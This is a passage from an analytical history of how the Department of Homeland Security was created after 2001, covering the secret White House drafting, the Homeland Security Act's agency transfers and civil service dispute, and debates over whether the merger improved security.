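Ridge tried a middle course, and Richard Falkenrath, one of his policy advisers, wrote a memo proposing to merge the Coast Guard, Customs and the INS into one border agency. Most of what is publicly known about the memo's fate comes from interviews that Brook, King and colleagues published in *Legislating Civil Service Reform* (2006). Bruce Lawlor, a National Guard major general on Ridge's staff, told them that some crossings on the southwest border had two lanes, one run by Customs and the other by the INS, and that each agency applied its own rules to the people coming in.

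Merging these agencies would have put one official in charge of the border without disturbing disaster relief or airport security. Ridge's staff showed drafts to the departments and looked for a consensus, but the departments that would lose agencies objected. Lawlor said the Cabinet secretaries "almost went into revolt" when the plan reached a meeting with Bush, and it went no further. Ridge later said he had been the only person at the time who thought the merger was a good idea.

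This tested whether access to the President was enough. Ridge had as much access as any adviser could expect and was proposing a limited remedy for a specific problem, but he still could not get the departments to agree. Bush could have overruled them and did not, so the failure shows the limits of a coordinator whose President has not made up his mind. In February 2002 Ridge complained to state emergency managers that there was "no line of accountability" at the border.

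### The dispute over testimony

Ridge's position in the White House was also supposed to protect him from Congress. In March 2002 Byrd asked him to testify about homeland security spending. The White House refused, saying that the President's staff did not ordinarily testify. Davis notes that, by tradition, national security advisers met members of Congress in private but did not testify in public. Joel Kaplan, a White House aide, told Brook and colleagues that Congress wanted one person who could account for everything the administration was doing on homeland security. Ridge was the obvious choice, but the tradition covered him as an assistant to the President.

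Ridge then offered to meet House committees behind closed doors. He met first with the House Appropriations Committee, while Byrd was holding a session on homeland security in the Senate. Ridge avoided formal testimony, but his refusal gave his critics a simple argument for a department, whose head would have to testify.

Maltzman and Adams argue that this independence made Ridge much less effective. Because his office was not established by statute, members of Congress felt free to encourage their allies in the agencies to resist him. They could also use the budget against him. In late 2001 Byrd added $15 billion to Bush's spending requests despite pleas from Ridge, and Daniels thought Byrd was trying to show who would lead on homeland security. In May 2002 the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee cut $400 million from the TSA's requested budget and called the agency "out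 of control". Maltzman and Adams treat the cut as Congress reasserting itself, though the TSA's spending was enough to explain it.

### Five aides and a secret plan

In April 2002, Daniels hinted that the administration might accept a department. He said that if a review then under way recommended a new structure, it might resemble the one in Lieberman's bill. That spring Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, organized a group to design a department in secret.

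The group's five members called themselves the G-5. They were Falkenrath, Lawlor and Kaplan, along with Mark Everson, the comptroller at the White House budget office, and Brad Berenson, a lawyer in the White House counsel's office. Five senior officials supervised them: Card, his deputy Josh Bolten, Daniels, the White House counsel Alberto Gonzales, and Nick Calio, who handled relations with Congress. The group met in the Presidential Emergency Operations Center, an underground command post at the White House.

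The Cabinet secretaries, the heads of the affected agencies, congressional leaders and the federal employees' unions were left out. Most of the Cabinet learned of the plan about a day before the public did. Kay Coles James, who ran the government's personnel office, got a call around midday asking her to come to the White House at six that evening. Everson then told her that Bush would announce the department the next day.

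The failed border merger was the main reason for the secrecy. Lawlor later said that the agencies would have looked at "turf first", according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in Governing's *Makings of a Disaster*. Kaplan told Brook and colleagues that the group kept its work secret at first so it could deliberate freely, and later because it believed that the merger had to happen all at once or opponents would pick it apart.

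The G-5 began with the eight agencies in the Senate bill and considered adding the FBI, the Secret Service, the National Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FAA. Cheney asked for more on bioterrorism, and the group added a fourth division to the three already planned. Falkenrath wanted a research laboratory, so he phoned a friend to ask which one would fit. The friend said Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, and they ended the call without discussing it further.

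This process left gaps that people in the agencies or on congressional staffs could have pointed out. When Falkenrath first met congressional staff, he found that "every one of these staffers" had spotted something the group had missed. According to Light, the plan left out a high-level policy planning unit, which Cabinet departments normally have, and a chief intelligence officer. The department got neither until 2005.

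None of the five was an expert on civil service law, though they were designing a personnel system for about 170,000 people. They had expected about four weeks to turn the plan into a bill, but by Falkenrath's account Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, wanted the text in five days. The White House brought in a drafter from the Justice Department and got the personnel section from James's office. Berenson said his team "basically just dropped their work into the bill". The bill, which reached Congress on 18 June, was only 38 pages long and left most details to the future secretary.

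Brook and colleagues doubt that an open process would have produced a better plan in time, or any plan at all. The proposed border merger supports their view, since it was far smaller and consultation still defeated it. But Bush was also less firmly committed to that merger. He took it to his Cabinet for discussion, whereas in June, according to Lawlor, he told the secretaries what he was going to do and asked if they had questions. If he had been as firm about a plan the agencies had already seen, he might still have succeeded. Brook and colleagues also suggest that bringing in the personnel office earlier could have eased some of the later disputes.

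### The proposal of 6 June

Bush announced the plan on television on the evening of 6 June 2002. The White House's published proposal, *The Department of Homeland Security*, divided the new department into four parts, which covered borders and transportation; emergency response; defenses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the analysis of threats and protection of infrastructure such as power plants. The department would absorb Customs, the INS, the Coast Guard, FEMA, the Secret Service and the TSA, which was not yet seven months old.

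The proposal's clearest example was a ship arriving at an American port. Customs was responsible for the goods on board, the INS for the people and the Agriculture Department for some of the cargo, while the Coast Guard had jurisdiction at sea. If these agencies were slow to share what they knew, a terrorist or a dangerous cargo could get through. Under the plan, one department could stop the ship, the people and the cargo before they reached the port. This was a good argument for merging the border agencies, as Ridge had wanted, but it did not explain why the same department should run the Secret Service or take over part of a nuclear laboratory.

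Bush's proposal kept the White House Office of Homeland Security alongside the new department, because the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department would stay outside the department and someone would still have to coordinate their work. Lieberman's bill of May also combined a department with a White House office.

The plan also protected some of the freedom from Congress that Daniels had defended. In *The Disaster after 9/11*, Perrow describes the government's options as White House control, power sharing between agencies, and congressional control. He classes the new department as congressional control, which Bush tried to limit. According to Maltzman and Adams, Bush's bill exempted parts of the department from the Freedom of Information Act and gave Congress less oversight of the department's spending and staff than Lieberman's bill did.

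An early poll found that 72 percent of the public supported the plan. Bush warned congressional leaders on 7 June to expect "a lot of turf protection in the Congress", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *June 2002 Intelligence News* (2002). Three days later Anne Laurent wrote that the "hastily and secretly composed" plan was all but certain to pass but "almost certainly doomed to fail". Government Executive's *Failure Foretold* (2005) reprinted her prediction after the department's difficult first years.

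### Why Bush changed his mind

Bush's reversal raises two questions: why he accepted a department after opposing one for more than six months, and why he wanted one so much larger than the border agency Ridge had suggested. Some of the evidence is relevant to only one of these questions.

The White House said that Bush had asked Ridge to study the structure of the whole government, and that the study and experience since the attacks had shown the need for a department. Some independent evidence supports this. Daniels mentioned a review in April, and Ridge had concluded well before June that his office was too weak to fix the border. But the proposal was written to win votes, and it did not describe the study's findings. The phone call about Livermore also does not suggest that a careful study determined which agencies to include.

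Another explanation is that Bush wanted to avoid a defeat in Congress. According to Gillies, Lieberman's committee approved his bill on 22 May, 15 days before Bush's announcement. Kaplan told Brook and colleagues that some in the White House felt that they had been "brought along kicking and screaming" and that a department would be created anyway. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from one of the five drafters and is unflattering to the administration. Still, defeat was not certain. The committee vote was 9 to 7 along party lines, Republicans controlled the House, and Bush had an approval rating of at least 74 percent and could have vetoed the bill. The White House had also begun to consider a department before the committee voted, so the vote could have added to the pressure but could not have started it.

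Maltzman and Adams argue that Bush gave in because Congress and the agencies had made Ridge's office ineffective, rather than because he feared losing a vote. Officially, the White House also said that the coordinator had failed, but it did not mention how much its own fight with Congress had contributed.

Gillies attributes the reversal to the November 2002 elections, arguing that Karl Rove, Bush's chief strategist, took the issue from Senate Democrats so that Republicans could campaign on it. Rove had said publicly that voters trusted Republicans to do a better job of protecting the country, and Republicans did make the department a campaign issue that autumn. But that campaign doesn't show why Bush changed his mind in the spring. Brook and colleagues don't list Rove among the five drafters or the five officials who supervised them, though he could still have influenced the decision.

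The timing of the announcement has also attracted suspicion. That day, the FBI agent Coleen Rowley was due to tell a Senate committee how her superiors had turned down her request to seek a warrant for a suspect's laptop before the attacks. Light points out that Bush's plan overshadowed her testimony in the news. The White House had an obvious reason to want that, but the drafting had begun weeks earlier, so this motive could explain only the choice of date.

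In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) accept that Bush did not want to be on the losing side, but argue that the merger's size also served domestic aims. Agencies like the Coast Guard would get new security duties without more money, so they would have to take resources from their legacy missions, the work unrelated to terrorism they did before the merger. An administration that wanted less environmental regulation, for example, could get it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

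They give three kinds of evidence:

- The administration pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its own aides had warned that the merger could harm security.
- Many legislators and agency employees understood that the merger threatened legacy missions. Cuellar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, adds that a bipartisan group in Congress tried to keep the Coast Guard out for this reason and failed.
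- Bush promised that the department would need no extra money, and the White House considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA. The article contends that these choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' other work.

The first two points show that the administration could have foreseen the damage, but not that it wanted the damage. The third is an inference about motive, and there are simpler explanations. A President who had opposed a department as "big government" had good reason to promise that it would not cost more. Light thinks the White House wanted the biggest merger in modern history in order to take the issue back from the Democrats, and the drafters' own stories suggest that they added agencies with little idea of what the agencies did. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that historians will have to judge how far Bush and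 his advisers consciously planned to weaken the agencies' other work.

The best evidence of a domestic aim concerns the civil service. Daniels told the drafters to include ideas from Bush's existing management program, and Lawlor told Brook and colleagues that the drafters saw the department as "an opportunity to change the way federal civil service is wrought". He said they all thought the system needed reform and hardly debated whether to include reform in the bill. This shows that the drafters used the bill to pursue a goal that had little to do with terrorism, but it does not explain why Bush wanted a department.

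## What the Homeland Security Act merged, left out and changed

Bush's bill became law in a little over five months, and the Congressional Research Service judged that he largely got what he wanted. The longest fight was over the rights of the department's employees. Congress changed the list of agencies much less, although several House committees had asked for changes.

### What the House did with its committees' advice

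Speaker Hastert sent parts of the bill, H.R. 5005, to the standing committees that dealt with each subject, and they had about three weeks to suggest changes. A nine-member select committee under Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, then decided what to accept. Armey's drafts of 9 and 18 July kept the main agencies from Bush's list. The select committee approved the bill on 19 July in a party-line vote. Its one notable change left the INS's administrative work in the Justice Department.

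Four of the standing committees had wanted to keep more out of the new department.

| Agency | Advice from House committees | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | Leave it where it was (Armed Services, Transportation) | Moved whole |
| FEMA | Leave it independent (Transportation) or move only its preparedness office (Judiciary) | Moved whole |
| Secret Service | Move it to the Justice Department (Judiciary) | Moved whole |
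| INS | Move only its enforcement work (Judiciary) | Split, with both parts going to DHS |
| Customs Service | Leave its revenue powers with the Treasury (Ways and Means) | Moved, but the Treasury kept the revenue powers |
| TSA | Move it once it was fully organized (Transportation) | Moved in March 2003 |
| Livermore laboratory | Leave it where it was (Armed Services) | Only its computing research program moved |

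Committees rarely like to lose agencies they oversee, so they had a stake in this advice, but some of it still reached the final law. Livermore, the laboratory the drafters had chosen over the phone, stayed mostly in the Energy Department.

The House rejected floor amendments that would have kept FEMA independent and preserved Customs as a distinct agency within the department. It passed the bill on 26 July by 295 to 132.

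### Twenty-two agencies and no definition

DHS combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees. Brook and King (2007), in *Civil Service Reform as National Security*, call the merger the largest and most complex federal reorganization since the creation of the Defense Department. The number of agencies depends on the definition used. The Congressional Research Service counted some three dozen agencies and programs in the main transfer, including an FBI office for domestic preparedness with 15 employees.

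Lieberman's bill of May 2002 covered about 119,500 people. Bush's plan would have moved three times as many organizations but only about 40 percent more people. By late July Lieberman had rewritten his bill to include largely the same agencies as Bush's, so the two parties no longer disagreed much about the department's size.

Neither side had used a definition of homeland security to decide what belonged in the department. The White House published one on 16 July, almost six weeks after it proposed the department. The select committee had that definition and another from a House committee, and adopted neither. The final text, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 107-296* (2002), opens with a list of definitions that includes "terrorism" and "American homeland" but not "homeland security". Without a definition, it was hard to say why the Secret Service should join and the Drug Enforcement Administration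 should not. The same law moved the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms to the Justice Department, though some had expected it to join DHS.

Scholars at the Brookings Institution warned in July that the plan merged too many activities, and they suggested leaving research for later. Senator Byrd offered an amendment to define homeland security and build the department in stages, which would have given Congress time to consider each transfer. The Senate rejected the amendment on 24 September by 70 to 28.

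Byrd's approach would not have been unusually slow, since Congress had considered a defense department for about three years before creating one in 1947. But a merger in stages would have given opponents more chances to block parts of it, as the White House drafters had feared.

### Four directorates and two agencies kept whole

The law divided most of the department into four directorates. The budget request for fiscal 2004, DHS's first full year, shows how unequal they were.

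| Directorate | Main contents | Request for fiscal 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Border and Transportation Security | Customs, the TSA, immigration enforcement | $14.5 billion |
| Emergency Preparedness and Response | FEMA, the national medical stockpile | $4.3 billion |
| Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection | Small offices from the FBI and other agencies | $829 million |
| Science and Technology | Research programs, mostly from the Energy Department | $803 million |

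The total was almost $29.4 billion, so about $9 billion was for work outside the directorates, such as that of the Coast Guard and the Secret Service.

Congress gave the secretary more formal power than the heads of some earlier departments had started with. When the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare opened in 1953, the law did not clearly put its secretary in charge of its programs, and secretaries often clashed with the officials who ran them. The Homeland Security Act vested every function of every officer and unit in the secretary. In practice, though, the number of officials who reported directly to the secretary limited how much one person could supervise. By the Congressional Research Service's reading, they were the heads of six main components, up to 12 assistant secretaries and about 14 other senior officials.

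The Coast Guard and the Secret Service stayed outside the directorates. In June the White House had promised that the Coast Guard would keep its identity as a military organization, according to Government Executive's *Full text of White House proposal for Homeland Security Department*. In a war, it could still operate as part of the Defense Department. The law also required the government to keep the Coast Guard's authorities, functions and capabilities "intact". Congress reaffirmed this duty in 2006, in a provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, a reference site for customs law.

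The Secret Service's main job was to protect the President and other leaders. The White House justified including it by citing its expertise in protecting major public events and its work against counterfeiting and cybercrime, which the White House called closely tied to terrorism. But the White House also wanted the service kept separate from the rest of the department. That weakened the case for moving it, since mergers are usually meant to combine related work.

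### Analyzing intelligence that others collected

The FBI and the CIA stayed outside DHS. The FBI would remain the lead law enforcement agency for preventing terrorist attacks, and the CIA would keep gathering intelligence overseas. DHS would combine information from both and from other agencies, compare the threats with weak points in places such as chemical plants, and issue warnings. The White House promised that DHS would "not become a domestic intelligence agency" and presented this as a protection for individual liberty.

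DHS would get some information from its own border agencies, but it depended on other agencies for most intelligence on terrorists. The law let its analysts receive information from across the government. Under Bush's reorganization plan, which CustomsMobile reproduces, they could request more and consult the Director of Central Intelligence about what to collect. They could not order an FBI agent to follow a lead. The FBI gave up two units with a total of 810 employees but kept the section that managed its computer intrusion cases.

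Critics who saw the attacks as an intelligence failure thought the plan left out the agencies that most needed reform. Their objection was strong because Ridge's experience as coordinator had shown how little an official could do by asking, and DHS would still have to ask the FBI and the CIA. In November 2002, before the law had passed, senior officials were reportedly discussing a separate domestic intelligence agency.

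Lieberman's proposed White House office would have coordinated the agencies outside DHS, under a director who needed Senate confirmation. Supporters argued that if the DHS secretary did this job, other departments would suspect him of favoring his own. The Senate removed the office from the bill on 17 September after a long debate, and the final law established a Homeland Security Council instead.

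### Splitting immigration and joining the border

Bush had long wanted to separate immigration services, such as applications for citizenship, from immigration enforcement. The House would have left the services in the Justice Department, while Lieberman's committee would have put the whole INS in one directorate of DHS. The final law moved both services and enforcement to DHS but put them in separate bureaus. The immigration courts stayed in the Justice Department, and the care of children who arrived without a parent or guardian went to the Department of Health and Human Services.

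DHS also took over the rules for granting visas, although the White House expected State Department staff abroad to go on handling the applications.

Ridge's reorganization of the border agencies is the clearest example of what consolidation let him do that coordination had not. On 30 January 2003, six days after becoming secretary, he announced that Customs and parts of the INS would go into the same bureau, with about 30,000 employees. A second bureau, with about 14,000, would handle immigration and customs enforcement. A year earlier, as coordinator, he had failed to persuade the Cabinet to merge the border agencies. As secretary, he could bring Customs and the INS together by reorganizing his own department, though the Coast Guard remained separate.

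### Moving an agency that was still being built

The White House argued that border security and transportation security were inseparable at international airports and seaports. It also said the Transportation Department could concentrate on moving people and goods if it gave up the TSA.

The House Transportation Committee's request to delay the TSA's move to the Department of Homeland Security was reasonable. When the TSA moved on 1 March 2003, it was still installing baggage machines and working through its backlog of background checks, so its managers had to finish setting up the agency while moving it into a new department. The Secretary of Homeland Security also replaced the Transportation Secretary as chair of the board that reviewed the TSA's emergency rules.

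### Protecting the work unrelated to terrorism

The merged agencies also rescued sailors, inspected plants, collected customs duties and chased counterfeiters. Congress could have left this work with the old departments, but dividing each agency would have added administrative costs and taken time, and members wanted to finish the bill before the session ended. Ridge acknowledged in June that the department would do a lot of such work and did not seem concerned.

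Bush's bill listed the department's antiterrorism missions and assumed that it would also carry on the merged agencies' other functions, according to Government Executive's *Bush administration analysis of homeland security legislation* (2002). The final law was stricter, making it part of the department's primary mission to ensure that these functions "are not diminished or neglected except by a specific explicit Act of Congress".

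That clause did not set a minimum level of staff or spending, so it would have been hard to prove that anyone had broken it. Congress protected customs revenue much more carefully:

- The secretary could not reduce the staff or resources for the work.
- He had to give two congressional committees 90 days' notice before significantly cutting customs services at any office or port.
- Customs money could not go to other parts of the department.
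- The President had to submit a separate budget request for Customs.

Importers and the Treasury would quickly notice if the government processed customs duties badly. The general clause gave people who relied on the Coast Guard for rescue no comparable list of guarantees. In 2003, Senate appropriators asked for an annual report on the money and staff devoted to each legacy mission, which would at least make cuts visible.

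Congress also used the act for changes that had little to do with the merger. It created a program to arm airline pilots, required DHS to appoint a privacy officer, and banned Operation TIPS, a plan to recruit citizens to report suspicious activity.

### What each side wanted on personnel

The core of the White House's plan for personnel flexibility was 68 words long. It allowed the secretary and the director of the Office of Personnel Management to set up a new personnel system for the department, "notwithstanding any other provision" of the part of federal law that covers the civil service.

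The practical case for a new personnel system was strong. The merging agencies had 17 unions, 77 collective bargaining agreements and 22 personnel offices. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Office of Personnel Management also counted 15 basic pay systems and 19 performance management systems. Employees doing similar jobs could be under different rules. Ridge argued that the secretary needed to move people quickly in an emergency.

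Unions represented about 46,000 of the department's future employees. The two main unions, the American Federation of Government Employees and the National Treasury Employees Union, feared that the administration would use the new system to end their contracts and remove protections against unfair treatment. The bill's wording gave them good reason to worry. Falkenrath, one of the drafters, told Brook and King, "We had no idea what we were 'notwithstanding.'" Within two days, he said, the unions had pointed out that the law the bill overrode contained the protections for whistleblowers. The White House denied wanting to remove those protections. But James, the personnel director, said her office had kept the text broad so it could fill in the details later, which meant employees had to trust the administration to write fair rules.

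A related dispute concerned the President's existing power to take an agency out of collective bargaining for reasons of national security. In a department devoted to security, a President might be able to justify doing that to almost any group of employees. The unions and their Democratic allies wanted to limit the power, but Bush insisted on keeping it.

A year earlier, Congress had given the TSA even broader freedom over its screeners without a comparable fight. The screeners were a new federal workforce and did not yet have contracts to lose. The inspectors and agents moving to DHS already had contracts, and their unions were experienced in dealing with Congress.

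### The stalled bill and the elections

The Senate began debating the bill on 3 September, starting from Lieberman's text, which kept the existing protections. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, proposed a version close to Bush's original, and Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed a compromise on personnel. Bush said he could accept Gramm's version but nothing less.

Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and neither side had them. Supporters of Lieberman's text had failed four times to end debate on it by 26 September, and an attempt to end debate on Gramm's text failed on 1 October. The Senate stopped work on the bill until after the elections.

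Each side later blamed the other. James said the administration had been willing to offer a lot. Maureen Gilman of the Treasury employees' union said her side had been willing to give up "virtually anything", but the White House wanted a campaign issue for the coming election. Both had reason to favor their own account, and Bush's refusal to accept less than Gramm's text is better evidence than either.

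Republicans campaigned on the delay. Their advertisements in Georgia portrayed Senator Max Cleland, a Democrat who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, as weak on national security. Bush went to Missouri several times to campaign for Jim Talent against Senator Jean Carnahan, and told voters that Talent would help him get a good homeland security bill. Cleland and Carnahan both lost, and Republicans won control of the next Senate.

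Brook and King rely mainly on interviews with people involved in the dispute. The interviews show how people in Washington understood the election result, but not how many voters cared about personnel rules. John Gartland, who handled relations with Congress for the personnel office, recalled that members wanted to get the bill out of the way after seeing what had happened to Cleland. The new Senate had not yet taken office, so the senators who let the bill pass in November were mostly the same ones who had blocked it in October.

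| Date in 2002 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | House passes H.R. 5005 | 295–132 |
| 13 November | House passes a compromise bill, H.R. 5710 | 299–121 |
| 13 November | Senate sets aside Lieberman's text | 50–47 |
| 15 November | Senate ends debate on the compromise | 65–29 |
| 19 November | Senate puts the compromise text into H.R. 5005 | 73–26 |
| 19 November | Senate passes H.R. 5005 | 90–9 |

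The House accepted the Senate's version on 22 November, and Bush signed it three days later. Six days before the Senate passed the bill by a wide margin, a change of two votes would have kept Lieberman's text under consideration.

### The final wording

The law gave Bush the authority to create a new personnel system, but with more conditions than his bill had. The system could not override merit hiring, equal pay for equal work or whistleblower protection, and it had to "ensure that employees may organize, bargain collectively" and take part in decisions through their unions.

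The secretary also had to follow a set procedure before changing the rules:

1. Send the unions a written proposal and normally give them 30 days to respond.
2. Tell Congress which of their recommendations he had rejected.
3. Meet the unions for at least 30 days to seek agreement, with a mediator if most of them asked for one.

The unions had won a right to be consulted, but if he then decided that more talks would not help, he could impose the rules anyway, and nobody could review that decision.

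On the President's power to end bargaining, the law looked like a victory for the unions. He could exclude an agency only if its mission had materially changed and most of its employees worked mainly on intelligence or terrorism investigations. But he could waive those limits if he found that they would substantially harm the department's ability to protect the country. All he had to do was send Congress a written explanation and wait 10 days. (Brook and King report that a waiver could last only four years, but the section on waivers does not set a time limit.)

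### How the courts and Congress undid the new rules

The Office of Personnel Management had hoped to have the system running by June 2003. A team of managers, employees and union representatives produced 52 options that autumn, and the government proposed regulations in February 2004. Ridge announced the final rules on 26 January 2005, and the unions sued the next day.

On 12 August 2005, three days before the rules were to take effect, Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that they did not ensure collective bargaining, which the law required, and were unfair to employees who appealed against discipline. A federal appeals court upheld her decision on bargaining in June 2006, and the administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court. Collyer gave DHS until July 2007 to revise the rules, start again or give up.

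Congress meanwhile withheld most of the money the administration requested. It provided $43.2 million of the $133.5 million requested for fiscal 2005 and $25 million of the $71.5 million requested for fiscal 2007. The department's authority to write such rules was also temporary, ending five years after its transition period.

Brook and King conclude that presenting civil service reform as a national security matter helped it pass, but that the secrecy and vague drafting probably caused delay and conflict afterward. The lawsuit supports their conclusion, since Congress had left the secretary to define collective bargaining and the court decided that he had gone too far. More than four years after the signing, the department still lacked the full personnel system that had delayed its creation.

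### Ninety-six days from signature to takeover

The White House began preparing for the merger five months before Bush signed the act. On 20 June 2002, two weeks after announcing the department, he set up a transition planning office in the White House budget office.

This early start helped Bush meet a tight schedule. The law gave him 60 days to send Congress a reorganization plan, and he sent it on the day of the signing. The department came into being on 24 January 2003, two days after the Senate confirmed Ridge as secretary by 94 to 0. Most of the agencies moved into it on 1 March, 96 days after the signing. The Plum Island animal disease laboratory was due to follow in June, and the government completed the remaining transfers by the end of September.

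The plan was fast partly because it left out difficult questions. It listed the date each agency would move, but did not cover the personnel, budgeting or computer systems that would make them work as one department. The public version also lacked its tables of funds. Congress did not have to approve the plan, though some members complained about the gaps. Officials did not settle on a headquarters until late January, when they chose a naval site in Washington after first planning to lease space in Virginia.

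### The claim that no new money was needed

The White House said the department would not "grow" government. It expected to pay for the new headquarters and the intelligence unit with savings from removing duplication, for example by training one group of inspectors to do the work of three and buying fewer separate computer systems.

On 9 July 2002 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the cost of the homeland security bill, H.R. 5005, at about $3 billion over five years, on top of what the agencies would spend anyway. That is a small increase of about $600 million a year, or 2 to 3 percent of the agencies' projected net spending of $20 billion in 2002 and $31 billion in 2007.

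The two claims differ partly in timing. A new department has to pay for its headquarters and managers from the start, but it saves money only after it closes duplicate offices and replaces old systems. By March 2004, DHS had cut the number of organizations handling its finances from 19 to 10, but its inspector general expected a single financial system to take years.

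## Whether the merger improved security

Supporters of DHS can point to several things the country lacked before 2003. One bureau, Customs and Border Protection, inspects both people and goods at border crossings. Congress can call one secretary to answer for failures, which it could not do while Ridge worked in the White House. The department's officers check travelers against a common terrorist watch list, and its grants help states and cities pay for training and equipment. Supporters also note that no terrorist attack on the scale of September 2001 has struck the United States since.

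The border bureau is the strongest part of this case, because Ridge had tried and failed to merge the border agencies when he was a coordinator. It is harder to show that the bureau stops more dangerous people or goods than its predecessors did. The merger made one agency responsible for planning vehicle inspections, but it did not guarantee that the plans would be good. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to Secretary Markwayne Mullin, the bureau has made progress in installing large X-ray machines for vehicles, but its plans for the southwest border omit nine crossings that carry nearly 40 percent of the passenger vehicles there.

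The common watch list is an improvement on the separate lists of 2001, but the FBI, not DHS, has run it since 2003. Perrow argues more broadly that the government could have made all its improvements to border, airline and immigration checks without reorganizing anything. That is plausible for airlines, where ATSA came before the merger, but less plausible for the border, where Ridge failed as coordinator.

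Having a department in charge of the grants did eventually help, though the money was badly distributed at first. Congress had written a formula that divided 40 percent of it equally among the states, and the administration distributed the rest by population instead of risk. By Perrow's figures, Wyoming received $61 a person, New York $25 and California $14, although terrorists had plotted against New York six times in a decade. When Congress planned a separate grant for cities under high threat, members pressed for more cities until about 50 qualified, and New York City's share fell from 25 percent to 7 percent. In December 2004 the department adopted a formula that matched the threat more closely, over the protests of small states, and the city's grant rose from $47 million to $208 million.

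The absence of another attack on the scale of September 2001 does not show whether the merger improved security, because there had been none before 2001 either. If such attacks occur by chance once every 50 years on average, the chance of none between March 2003, when DHS took over its agencies, and October 2026 would be about 62 percent even if the merger had achieved nothing. If terrorists would otherwise have carried out one every ten years on average, the chance falls to about 9 percent, and the absence of attacks would be good evidence that something had worked. But that could have been locked cockpit doors, passengers' readiness to fight hijackers, the war against al Qaeda or better work by the FBI, none of which depended on the merger.

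### New duties without new money

Cohen and colleagues argue that unfunded security duties took resources from the agencies' legacy missions, a claim that can be tested against budgets and work logs. They also conclude that security itself appears to have suffered.

The claim about money is mostly right. Cuéllar (2007) notes in *Running Aground* that the GAO warned the merger could succeed only with substantial budget increases. Perrow reports that politicians advertised $40 billion for the department, but a third of that went to other agencies, such as the Pentagon. Five of the merged agencies had brought $19 billion of the remaining $27 billion with them, so at most $8 billion could have been new.

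By the department's own figures, the share of its resources devoted to legacy missions fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. Apart from emergency money, its total budget hardly changed, so spending on those missions would have fallen by about three quarters. Some of that drop may come from how agencies labeled their work, since they had good reason to describe it as security.

### The Coast Guard's hours

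The Coast Guard is a better test because it logs the hours that its boats, cutters and aircraft spend on each mission. In the two years before the attacks, it spent 62 percent of those hours on work unrelated to homeland security. Cuéllar gives these figures for the period that followed.

| Coast Guard work | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hours protecting fish and other marine life | Down 33 percent | Year to March 2003 |
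| Hours on marine safety | Down 43 percent | Year to March 2003 |
| Hours protecting the marine environment | Down 64 percent | Year to March 2003 |
| Spending on the marine environment | From over $250 million a year to under $150 million | 2001 to 2005 |
| New safety and environmental rules | From about 3.8 a year to 2.6, then to 2 | Late 1990s, then 2001–2002, then inside DHS |

The Coast Guard joined DHS on 1 March 2003, so 11 of the 12 months with reduced hours came before the move, as did two thirds of the drop in new rules. After the attacks, the service had to escort ships into port, guard Navy vessels and search merchant ships for weapons, all with an aging fleet. The figures therefore support the link between unfunded new duties and neglected old ones, but they also show that this can happen without joining a new department. Cuéllar's own history includes another case, the Bureau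 of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. While still part of the Treasury, the bureau began tracing guns from crime scenes and helping prosecutors without a matching increase in staff. Its inspection rate for gun dealers fell from 54.7 percent in 1969 to 4.8 percent in 1998.

The merger could still have made the Coast Guard's losses permanent, as Cuéllar believes. Its budget rose after the move, but much of the increase went to replacing old ships and doing more security work. Auditors later reported slight recoveries in legacy hours, mainly in areas such as fisheries. They left out marine safety and environmental protection because, they said, the Coast Guard did most of that work without boats or aircraft. Cuéllar doubts this explanation, but if it is correct, the steep early drops in hours for marine safety and environmental protection also exaggerate the damage.

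One of his figures can't be right as it stands. He cites a newspaper report that hours spent on homeland security had risen by 1,200 percent by 2005. If security took 38 percent of the fleet's hours before the attacks, that increase would have required almost five times the hours the whole fleet had worked. The figure probably refers to something narrower, such as port security.

There is less support for the claim that security suffered. Perrow writes that security rose from 10 percent to 50 percent of the Coast Guard's activity on the Ohio River at Pittsburgh, which meant more protection for the river but less help for boaters. He also describes an underfunded Border Patrol, which had 330 agents for about 4,000 miles of Canadian border in 2002 and did not get more resources until 2004. But that shortage began before the merger, so DHS can be blamed only for not ending it sooner.

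### Central control of scattered agencies

Perrow objects mainly to the department's structure, which more money would not have changed. He thinks Congress chose central control when the problem needed central coordination. Groups like al Qaeda work in loose networks and strike unpredictably, so in his view police, border officers and others on the spot need room to use their own judgment. He also argues that very large organizations with varied tasks cannot run on orders from the top, and that they work when the center states its aims clearly and makes sure units share information.

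Perrow's example is the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention knew anthrax as a disease of livestock and farm workers, and suddenly had to deal with the FBI. An official told him that she reached the right office only because she had met an FBI agent at an unrelated conference a year earlier. The merger could not have solved this, since both agencies stayed outside DHS. Perrow recommends frequent drills at which people from different agencies get to know one another. DHS deserves some credit for this, because a unit it took over from the Justice Department was running about 300 high-quality exercises a year.

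Perrow admits that the people who want the government's structure to match the terrorists' have not offered a compelling theory of why it should. Police forces, for example, are not organized like burglars. His preferred alternative, a White House coordinator, also needed a President willing to overrule the Cabinet, as the failed border merger had shown. Depending on such unusual commitment is risky when the problem is permanent.

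In the master's thesis *Stunted Growth*, Fronczak (2013) argues instead that the department has too little authority. For 2010, Congress spread $70 billion of homeland security money across 32 agencies. DHS often has to persuade states, companies and other departments because it has no power to compel them. Fronczak proposes giving DHS more legal authority and moving some functions into it and others out. Perrow and Fronczak may both be right, because DHS runs agencies whose tasks have little in common and lacks authority over some of the organizations whose help it needs most.

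### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

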